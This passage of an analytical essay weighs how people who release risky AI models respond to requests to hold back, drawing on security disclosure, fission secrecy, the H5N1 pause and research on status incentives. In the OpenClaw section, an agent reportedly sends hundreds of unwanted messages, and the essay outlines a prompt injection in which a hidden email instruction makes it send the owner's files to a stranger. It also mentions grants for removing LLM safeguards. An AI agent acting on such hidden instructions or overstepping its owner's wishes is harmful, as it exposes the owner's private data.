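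The 60% figure counts researchers who worried that a vendor might threaten them. It doesn't measure how many had been threatened. In *Vulnerability Disclosure and Handling Surveys* (2016), an employee of the security company Rapid7 who worked on the subject recalls researchers who kept quiet because they feared lawyers, and others who saw no point in writing to vendors that never respond. Companies, meanwhile, were terrified of extortion. A worried man at a non-profit had asked for help with a researcher's message, and the employee thought his concern was quite understandable.

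Actual threats seem to be common too, though they often fail. *Under Pressure* (2026), a survey of security researchers and journalists, found that half had received at least one legal threat and most did not retract or change their work. People who gave in and signed a promise of silence are probably less likely to answer such a survey, so the real success rate of threats may be higher.

The NTIA figures are the best evidence so far that being ignored leads people to publish. They cover hundreds of people, whereas the Brown University copy of GPT-2 was one case with two releasers who hadn't asked for advice. But the respondents were volunteers who already cared about disclosure, and they may have been tempted to blame the vendor when explaining their own behaviour. They also didn't say whether the replies they received were polite. Besides showing respect, a reply tells the finder whether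 a fix is coming, which is a good reason to wait even if the message is curt.

### Michael Lynn and Cisco

In July 2005 Michael Lynn planned to explain at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas, how an attacker could take full control of Cisco routers, which carried most of the internet's traffic. According to eWeek's *Lessons to Learn from Cisco vs. Lynn*, Cisco said it had fixed the flaw in software issued since April. Two days before the talk, Lynn's employer, Internet Security Systems (ISS), cancelled it at Cisco's urging. CITP Blog's *ISS Caught in the Middle in Cisco Security Flap* reports that Cisco employees then ripped his paper out of every copy of the printed proceedings. ISS told him to speak about something else.

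Lynn resigned and presented part of the original talk anyway. According to *Cisco Harasses Security Researcher* (Schneier, 2005), he predicted on stage that Cisco and ISS would sue him and added "bring it on". He said he was doing what was right for the country. He also pointed the audience to his résumé and asked if anyone could give him a job.

Lynn's case ended within about a day, when he accepted a permanent court order that barred him from discussing the talk further and required him to hand over his material. In its *Statement on Federal District Court Injunction (Black Hat Presentation)* (2005), Cisco maintains that it objected to his going outside the established process, not to the discovery itself. Lynn told reporters he had no regrets, according to eWeek's *Researcher Defends Decision to Spill Beans on IOS Flaw*. The conference organisers spent more than three months dealing with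 lawyers before Cisco and ISS dropped the suit against them.

Cisco's pressure worked on ISS, which had a business to protect, but not on Lynn, who could quit. The court order silenced him only after the talk, and the slides soon spread online. The threats also provoked other people. A report carried by LinuxSecurity describes half a dozen researchers trying to break into two Cisco routers that week in response to what they saw as censorship. This is a good example of reactance, although it came from people Cisco hadn't sued. Half a dozen people at a hacker conference are not a representative sample, and some of them might have wanted to examine the routers after the talk anyway.

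### The Windows exploits of 2026

In a more recent case, bad treatment may have driven a finder to publish, but the facts are disputed. On 2 April 2026 someone calling himself Nightmare Eclipse published an exploit (working attack code) for a flaw in Windows that Microsoft hadn't fixed. He claimed that he had tried to report flaws properly and that Microsoft had deleted the account he used to do so. Will Dormann, a security analyst, found the story plausible. Windows Central's *Microsoft fired the skilled people, leaving flowchart followers* (2026) takes its headline from Dormann's complaint that cost-cutting had ruined the team that handles such reports. Microsoft said Nightmare Eclipse hadn't shared the details of these flaws with it before publishing.

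In May, GitHub, which Microsoft owns, removed his account. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's GitHub bans security researcher who posted zero-day Windows exploits* reports that he called this vindictive and promised a reckoning on 14 July. Microsoft then published a post criticising the releases and saying its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity". Many researchers read that as a threat to sue or prosecute people who publish flaws. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft employee who founded the security company Luta Security, said it would only make researchers distrust Microsoft. Within days Microsoft denied that it planned legal action over security research, according to SC Media's *Microsoft denies legal action against researchers after slamming BlueHammer publisher* (2026).

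The retreat didn't stop him. iTnews' *Vengeful researcher drops ShieldBreak Windows zero-day on Patch Wednesday* (2026) describes another exploit in August, and he published a tenth on 8 September. A few days later he said who he was and why he was doing it. Burnel's *Windows Zero-Days* (2026) summarises his account. He is Abdelhamid Naceri, a former member of the Microsoft team that deals with security flaws. Microsoft dismissed him in September 2024, saying he had put customers at risk by sharing information about a flaw with outsiders, and he says it never told him what he had supposedly shared. He turned down a settlement, sued in Germany, and lost almost everything after spending more than $200,000. He now says the dispute was never about bounties and presents the exploits as a protest against his dismissal.

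This is only Naceri's side, since Microsoft hadn't publicly answered it by mid-September. If it is broadly true, a quick and friendly reply to a bug report in 2026 would probably have made no difference, because his grievance was about a job he had lost 18 months earlier. By 22 September he had released another exploit, according to *Nightmare Eclipse Drops New Microsoft Defender Exploit After Revealing Identity* (Kovacs, 2026).

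There is also little sign that the ban and the apparent threat made him publish faster. He released six exploits in the seven weeks or so before GitHub removed his account and four in the next fifteen weeks, although his furious posts from May, read on their own, suggested he would speed up. He may have slowed because he was running out of material.

### Szilard's request to Joliot

Physicists faced a much larger danger in 1939. News had just spread that uranium atoms could split, a process called fission. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, saw that if each split released enough neutrons to split further atoms, the resulting chain reaction might power a bomb. On 2 February he wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the strongest French group. According to his recollections in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard asked that physicists in Britain, France and the United States discuss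 the matter privately, and that they publish nothing on it if fission turned out to release neutrons and a chain reaction looked possible.

Szilard wrote courteously and gave his reasons, and Joliot had once offered to let him use new equipment in Paris for an experiment, so tone wasn't the obstacle. But the request came from one man and concerned a result nobody had yet obtained. Szilard promised to cable if there was news, and the French heard nothing more. In March Joliot, Hans von Halban and Lew Kowarski found the neutrons and published the result in *Nature*.

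That same week, Szilard, Enrico Fermi and Edward Teller were discussing whether the Americans should publish similar findings. Fermi wanted to publish but agreed to accept the majority's view, which is almost exactly what Bostrom and colleagues recommend. Within a day or two they learned of the French paper, and their restraint seemed pointless.

They tried again. According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, Szilard's circle enlisted the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, and leading American and British physicists agreed to stop publishing. Joliot refused. His group cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late. They pointed out that Szilard's promised cable had never arrived, and that the American press had reported related work in February. The Smyth Report similarly says that an American letter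 in the journal *Physical Review* apparently led him to refuse.

The timing was bad, and the French had reason to doubt that the Americans would keep to the agreement. If the French withheld their results and somebody else published, they would lose credit for the discovery and gain no safety. Withholding results would also have ended what a member of the French side, in a recollection published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, describes as "a kind of collaboration by publication" with Fermi, in which each team built on the other's papers. A ban would have meant trusting distant competitors whose laboratories they couldn't inspect. In April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission released.

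According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, physicists' self-censorship took more than another year to become fairly complete. In 1940 Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists, who had measured it wrongly, gave up on graphite, so the secrecy may have mattered a great deal. That May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper and asked whether he should withhold it. His question suggests that caution had become a publication norm and no longer depended on Szilard reaching each author before publication. Szilard had been making the same case for secrecy since 1939, but by 1940 there was a war, and physicists could see colleagues withholding papers too.

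### The H5N1 pause

In 2011 two teams altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for people. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Centre in the Netherlands submitted his team's paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the universities of Wisconsin and Tokyo submitted his to *Nature*. On 20 December the US government asked both journals to publish the main conclusions without the details that would let someone repeat the work. Scientific American's *Scientists Call for 60-Day Suspension of Mutant Flu Research* (2012) reports that the government was acting on the advice of the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB).

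A month later, 39 flu researchers announced a voluntary 60-day pause on such experiments, according to Richards's *A Call to Stop H5N1 Research*. They included Kawaoka and Fouchier, who was the lead signer. CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies* says the two had promoted the idea with Paul Keim, the NSABB's chair, and modelled it partly on the 1970s pause in genetic engineering. The two people with the most to lose had therefore helped to write the terms. They could also sign without admitting that the work was wrong, because the letter said the pause would be used to explain the work's benefits and discuss its risks.

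The pause was voluntary, but the scientists may have offered it to avoid a longer ban. Newspapers were debating whether the virus could start a pandemic, and the US government funded much of the research and had already intervened with the journals. Keim's approach looks respectful, but he chaired the board whose advice had led to the government's request, so we can't separate the effect of his manner from that of his leverage.

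The argument had started over two finished papers, but the pause also covered new experiments. The NSABB dropped its objection in March 2012 after seeing revised versions and further data, and both papers were out with their methods by the end of June. The pause on experiments lasted about a year instead of 60 days. Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka argued in 2012 that it should end, and in January 2013 a letter endorsed by 40 scientists ended it for countries that had dealt with the safety issues, according to CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends*. The researchers accepted a delay and then published what they had wanted to publish. Whether the public gained anything depends on what governments and laboratories did during that year. They did at least discuss new rules, which was the stated purpose of the pause.

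### Which lessons carry over to AI models

Coordinated disclosure works because flawed software usually has an owner who can reply and fix it. Often nobody can do the same for the harms of a released model. If a model writes convincing propaganda or makes fake nudes, its developer can't issue a patch to the people it may harm. Models that attack software are a partial exception, because that software has owners. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview resembles coordinated disclosure, because the chosen organisations could use the time to fix their own products. It is harder to see whom the developer of GPT-4chan should have notified, apart from Hugging Face and the 4chan board's users.

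The old case for full disclosure is also weaker for AI, because releasing a new model usually creates a new danger. A security flaw already exists when someone finds it, so keeping quiet leaves users exposed to anyone else who has found it. Zhang's argument that the public needs to know what machines can fake is closer to the security case, but announcing a model without releasing it meets much of that need.

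The finding about replies applies best to AI, and acting on it would take little effort. The NTIA working group cited an estimate that 94% of the world's 2,000 largest companies had no established channel for outsiders to report flaws. Gokaslan and Cohen wrote to the GPT-2 paper's authors rather than to OpenAI's separate address. A laboratory that wants people to consult it before copying a restricted model could therefore put a contact in the paper and make sure somebody answers. This wouldn't influence a releaser like Naceri, who says he published out of anger over something else.

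Deadlines transfer less easily to AI, because it is often unclear who would use the time. In security, the vendor is supposed to use the 90 days to write a fix. Delays can also run long, as when the H5N1 researchers' 60-day pause lasted about a year. A releaser might agree more readily if the request came with an end date and a way to establish in the meantime who did the work first.

Joliot's refusal is the most worrying precedent for private persuasion. He received a courteous letter from a physicist he knew, and later an appeal backed by much of the field, but he published anyway because he doubted that others would wait. Only a handful of laboratories could have done his experiment, whereas thousands of people can now fine-tune an open model. Anyone making a similar request today would do better to get the other capable groups to agree first, and to write before the work is finished.

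## How far do status and recognition drive the decision?

Joliot's team stood to lose the credit for a discovery if it kept quiet and somebody else published. The sociologist Robert Merton thought such fears came from the way science works, because a scientist who publishes a finding gives it away and keeps only the recognition for having been first. In *Priorities in Scientific Discovery* (1957), he pointed out that scientists had fought for centuries over who found something first, that even modest people joined in, and that colleagues with nothing to gain often took up their cause. He concluded that vanity couldn't be the whole explanation.

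If Merton was right, a critic who asks a scientist to withhold a result is asking her to give up recognition for her work. People who release AI models may also want the grant or job that a well-known release can lead to. Attention from researchers they admire may matter more to them than money, as 9eB1 thought it did to Leahy. Some people also try to please an audience that enjoys defiance, and Kilcher had such an audience.

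| What the releaser wants | What holding back costs her | What condemnation might do |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for being first | Most of the credit, if a rival then publishes | Little |
| A reputation that brings money or work | The users who would have built it | Put off some employers |
| Attention from people she admires | Possibly nothing, because they can talk to her beforehand | Hurt, if it comes from those people |
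| Approval from an audience that likes defiance | The approval | Increase the approval |

Attention is the easiest of these for a critic to supply, because an admired researcher can call the releaser before she decides whether to publish. OpenAI did this with Leahy, and he still planned to publish. Attention may remove one of a releaser's reasons to publish, but it doesn't give her a reason to withhold the work.

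### Hidden motives

In *The Elephant in the Brain* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson and the writer Kevin Simler make a strong general case that people often act for selfish reasons, including status. They argue that people hide these reasons even from themselves, because those who sincerely believe in their own good intentions are better at convincing others. For each area of life, they take the usual explanation of people's behavior, collect facts that fit it badly, and look for a motive that fits better. For instance, they conclude that students don't go to school mainly to learn the material.

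Hanson, who argues that people have hidden motives, said in an interview that the motive people usually give also plays a part, though a smaller one than they like to admit. Pace quoted the interview during the argument about Leahy.

The theory that people act for status, though, can explain either choice in a single decision equally well, so it doesn't predict which one a person will make. If Leahy had published, the explanation would be that he wanted to be the student who beat OpenAI. Since he held back, the explanation is that he wanted people to remember him for his principles.

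Hanson and Simler have a partial answer, since their puzzles come from patterns across many people, not one man's essay. A status theory of AI releases could make real predictions if its proponents specified in advance which choice would earn more status. It might predict that releasers hold back more often when they can get full credit without publishing, or that few people publish anonymously. The programmer behind DeepNude was anonymous, and the man who released the Windows exploits in 2026 was at first anonymous too. But the first was selling an app and the second had a grievance against Microsoft, so neither case is much evidence about people who give their work away. Even an anonymous releaser can care about the reputation of a pseudonym, as experiments on Wikipedia editors show.

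### Awards for unpaid work

Wikipedia's editors are volunteers, and many use pseudonyms. They can thank one another with a "barnstar", a digital badge that anyone can post on another editor's page. The badge is free to give and has no cash value.

In *Experimental Study of Informal Rewards in Peer Production* (2012), Restivo and van de Rijt took the 1% of 144,120 active English Wikipedia editors with the most edits and excluded anyone who already had a barnstar (an informal award) or special administrative powers. They picked 200 of the rest at random, gave 100 of them a barnstar, and tracked all 200 for 90 days. Both groups slowed down, as people chosen for being unusually busy tend to do, but the group with barnstars slowed down less. Fourteen editors without the award stopped editing altogether, compared with five who had received it.

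Restivo and van de Rijt report a 60% difference in median productivity. Their medians are 2.94 and 2.21 times each editor's output in the month before the award, which looks more like a 33% difference. The 60% figure would be right if both totals include that earlier month, because subtracting it leaves 1.94 and 1.21 for the 90 days.

The award also led to more awards. Other editors later gave barnstars to 12 people in the award group and only two in the comparison group, although those 12 hadn't been working harder than the rest of their group. Some editors evidently recognised people because somebody else already had.

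In a follow-up, Restivo and van de Rijt gave awards to editors at several levels of activity, and only those in the top 1% did more work as a result. In the less active groups, all still in the top 10%, editors who received an award were more likely to stop contributing than those who didn't.

But awards did keep more beginners editing in a larger experiment on the German-language Wikipedia, which Gallus (2017) describes in *Fostering Public Good Contributions with Symbolic Awards*. Every month from September 2012 to July 2013, she screened out vandals and advertisers, then randomly chose 150 newcomers for an award that several respected editors had publicly backed. The final sample had 4,007 people. In the month after the award, 42% of the winners edited again, compared with 35% of the others. A year later the figures were 26% and 23%, a smaller but still detectable gap. An award from a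 group of respected editors may mean more to a beginner than a stranger's badge does, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to be sure.

Status may not be the main reason the award worked. Gallus suggests that it could also have made newcomers feel part of the community, shown them that someone valued their work, or told them that someone was checking it, and her experiment can't separate these explanations. Only 5.8% of winners copied the award onto their profile page, though she treats this figure as a minimum because openly showing off can look bad. Winners were also more likely to join the discussions in which editors coordinate their work (19% did so in the first month, compared with 13% of the others). This work is tedious and few readers see it, so doing it fits a sense of belonging at least as well as a desire for status.

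The size of the effect is relevant to Hanson and Simler's claim. The award changed the first-month behavior of about seven in every hundred newcomers, and the rest would have stayed or left anyway. So a little recognition influences a minority of people. But a badge on a page that few people read is very little recognition compared with the thousands of downloads and the news story that a releaser may expect.

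A more serious difficulty in applying these results to risky AI work is that all the awards were for contributing and none were for holding back. Where the awards worked, people contributed more. If the results carry over to AI at all, they suggest that praising someone's release makes another release more likely. A polite critic who opens by complimenting the engineering may therefore encourage the very thing she objects to, and would do better to praise any care the releaser has taken.

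### Grants and a job for people who released

In August 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz announced grants for open-source AI developers, and said it would take no stake in return. In *Supporting the Open Source AI Community*, Bornstein and Radovanovic (2023) explained that many small teams and individuals couldn't afford to finish or maintain their projects. They praised several kinds of work, including "removing censorship from LLM [large language model] outputs".

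This was Hartford's speciality, and he was one of the first recipients. He said in 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds ‘Uncensored’ AI* that the firm had paid for the computing behind his Dolphin project but had no control over the project. The only condition was that the firm could decide whether he should thank it publicly. The firm also planned a dinner where recipients could meet and perhaps come up with start-up ideas. It didn't say how much it was giving.

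Hartford's own model descriptions support his account. Cognitive Computations' *Dolphin 3.0 Llama 3.1 8B* thanks the firm for a grant that made the first Dolphin possible and helped him set up his computers at home. dphn's *Dolphin 2.2 70B* also credits the firm with sponsoring the training of a much larger uncensored model.

Hartford had been publishing uncensored models since the spring, before the grant, so the grant can't explain why he started, though it helps explain how he kept going. His supporters say someone had tried to get him fired over this work. Within months, a famous investor was paying for more of it. The money paid for computing power he needed, so we can't tell how much the recognition mattered by itself.

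The firm rewarded developers for measuring models as well as for removing their restrictions. *Announcing Our Latest Open Source AI Grants* (Bornstein and Radovanovic, 2023) describes a second round of grants that December, mostly for tools to train, run and evaluate language models and for projects on visual AI. *Advancing Open Source AI Through Benchmarks and Bold Experimentation* (Radovanovic and Bornstein, 2025) describes a third, in June 2025, whose recipients included the makers of two respected tests of AI ability and a pseudonymous researcher called Pliny, who probes the limits of AI systems.

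OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger after he launched OpenClaw in November 2025. OpenClaw is a free AI agent that can clear its owner's inbox, book a restaurant or check in for a flight. Mijares Torres (2026) reports in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg* that one user said it had sent hundreds of unwanted messages after getting access to iMessage. Security experts were worried more generally because the program can see private data, reads material from strangers, and can send messages to the outside world. A stranger might hide an instruction in an email, and the program might follow it and send the stranger its owner's files.

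OpenAI hired Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, in February 2026, as these concerns were growing. Sam Altman called him "a genius" in the announcement, which is quoted in *OpenClaw and OpenAI* (2026). OpenClaw was to move to a foundation and remain open source. In MacStories' *OpenClaw Creator Peter Steinberger Joins OpenAI*, Steinberger said OpenAI already sponsored the project and had made strong commitments to let him spend time on it.

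OpenAI was hiring Steinberger after he had built a very popular product, and there is no sign that it valued him for its security problems. The danger was mainly to OpenClaw's own users, so this isn't a typical case of dual-use work. The job may lead to a safer tool, since Steinberger wrote that making an agent his mother could use would take "a lot more thought on how to do it safely". He said his original goal had been to have fun and inspire people. If so, he wasn't looking for a job when he published, although Hanson and Simler would expect people to describe their motives roughly this way.

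Whatever his motives, other developers have seen him release a risky tool, attract public warnings, and join a leading laboratory about three months later. Someone who had spent the same winter securing a similar agent before publishing it would have had no users and probably no call from Altman. His example may encourage people to publish early, even if nobody at OpenAI intended that.

### Recognition for holding back

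In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, recommended in *Managing the Risks of AI Research* that leaders of research organisations commend researchers who identify possible harms from their work. Such praise takes almost no effort or money, and the Wikipedia experiments give some reason to think that recognition this simple can work.

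But identifying a harm is different from holding back. In many of the cyberattack papers that Happe and Cito reviewed, the researchers acknowledged the danger but reported no concrete measure against it. A laboratory that commended everyone who mentioned misuse would have praised them.

Since 2021, conferences have done more to require researchers to think about harm than to praise them for it. NeurIPS, for example, uses a checklist with questions about a paper's possible negative effects. A researcher who answers them carefully may avoid trouble with reviewers but won't become known for it. Laboratories may praise cautious researchers internally without outsiders hearing about it.

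Public thanks haven't clearly favoured restraint either. OpenAI thanked both Leahy and the Brown University pair, although only Leahy had held back his model. Amodei won praise for proposing a slowdown, but he runs a leading AI company. An unknown developer who quietly deletes a model can't expect similar praise.

Computer security handles credit better, because someone who finds a flaw and waits for the fix can still be publicly acknowledged. An AI developer could also keep her model private and still show when she finished it. She would run the model's file through a hash function, which produces a short code that would almost certainly change if the file did, and publish the code that day. If she released the model a year later, anyone could recompute the code, and a match would show that she had the file by the earlier date.

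The code wouldn't show whether the model was any good, so a trusted outsider would have to test it and publish the scores. Leahy's copy would have scored badly, which would have saved him some embarrassment and made other people worry less. This arrangement would suit someone like Joliot, who wanted credit for a result, but it would do little for someone like Hartford, whose followers want the models themselves.

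### Threats to publish

Leahy's public deadline got him a call with OpenAI, while Gokaslan and Cohen's private emails got no reply. A student who noticed this might conclude that the best way to meet prominent researchers is to threaten to publish something they fear.

Suppose attention from such people is worth A to her, and a private email gets it with probability q. A public threat almost certainly gets it, but she loses c through embarrassment and annoyed colleagues. If she wants only attention, the threat is the better choice when A − c > qA, or c < (1 − q)A. If laboratories answer one private email in ten, she gains by threatening unless c is more than 90% of A. If they answer eight in ten, she gains only if c is below 20% of A.

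Laboratories can weaken the incentive to threaten a release by answering private messages. They could also refuse to talk to anyone who makes a threat, but that is riskier, because they can't tell who is bluffing, and someone who is serious may release the work.

There is little sign that Leahy's treatment inspired imitators. Gokaslan and Cohen, for example, set no public deadline. To make a credible threat, an imitator would also have needed a model worth worrying about, and building one in 2019 took weeks of work and a lot of donated computing. It takes much less now that people can modify a powerful open model.

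On LessWrong, one commenter argued that the cooperative thing would have been for Leahy to email OpenAI privately instead of issuing a public ultimatum. Pace replied that Leahy could reasonably have expected no answer from such a large organisation, and pointed out that the decisive conversation, with Shlegeris, had happened only because of the public announcement. He was also glad that people had seen someone respect a new norm even though they believed it was unhelpful in this case.

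The critic answered that Pace was reasoning from hindsight. Leahy couldn't have known that a stranger would write to him with a better argument, or been nearly certain that OpenAI would ignore him. The critic added that Leahy could have settled the matter privately and explained his decision in public afterwards.

Another participant saw an advantage in announcing the release first. Readers who identify with a rebel may follow him when he changes his mind, so a public reversal could persuade people OpenAI would never reach. The critic thought planning this would be deceptive. The participant pointed out that Leahy had openly said he was willing to be convinced, and compared this to scientists registering a study before they know the results. The critic then withdrew the charge of deception as too harsh, but still thought the tactic would make it harder for people to cooperate.

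Pace's and the critic's positions were closer than they first seemed. Pace asked whether it would have been all right to give OpenAI a week's notice and then publish the reasoning for everyone to criticise. The critic said that was very close to what they would have done. The critic might have emailed OpenAI, waited two or three days, and then warned that they would go public if they heard nothing in another two or three days.

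This is essentially coordinated disclosure on a shorter timetable, and Leahy would have lost very little by it. He gave his readers 25 days, so a private week at the start would still have left more than two weeks for people like Shlegeris to find him. A public threat would also have been less useful for getting attention, because OpenAI would already have had a chance to talk to him. Alternatively, he could have asked publicly, without naming a date, whether he should release the model. That might have reached the same strangers with less pressure on OpenAI, although without a deadline some of them might never have written.
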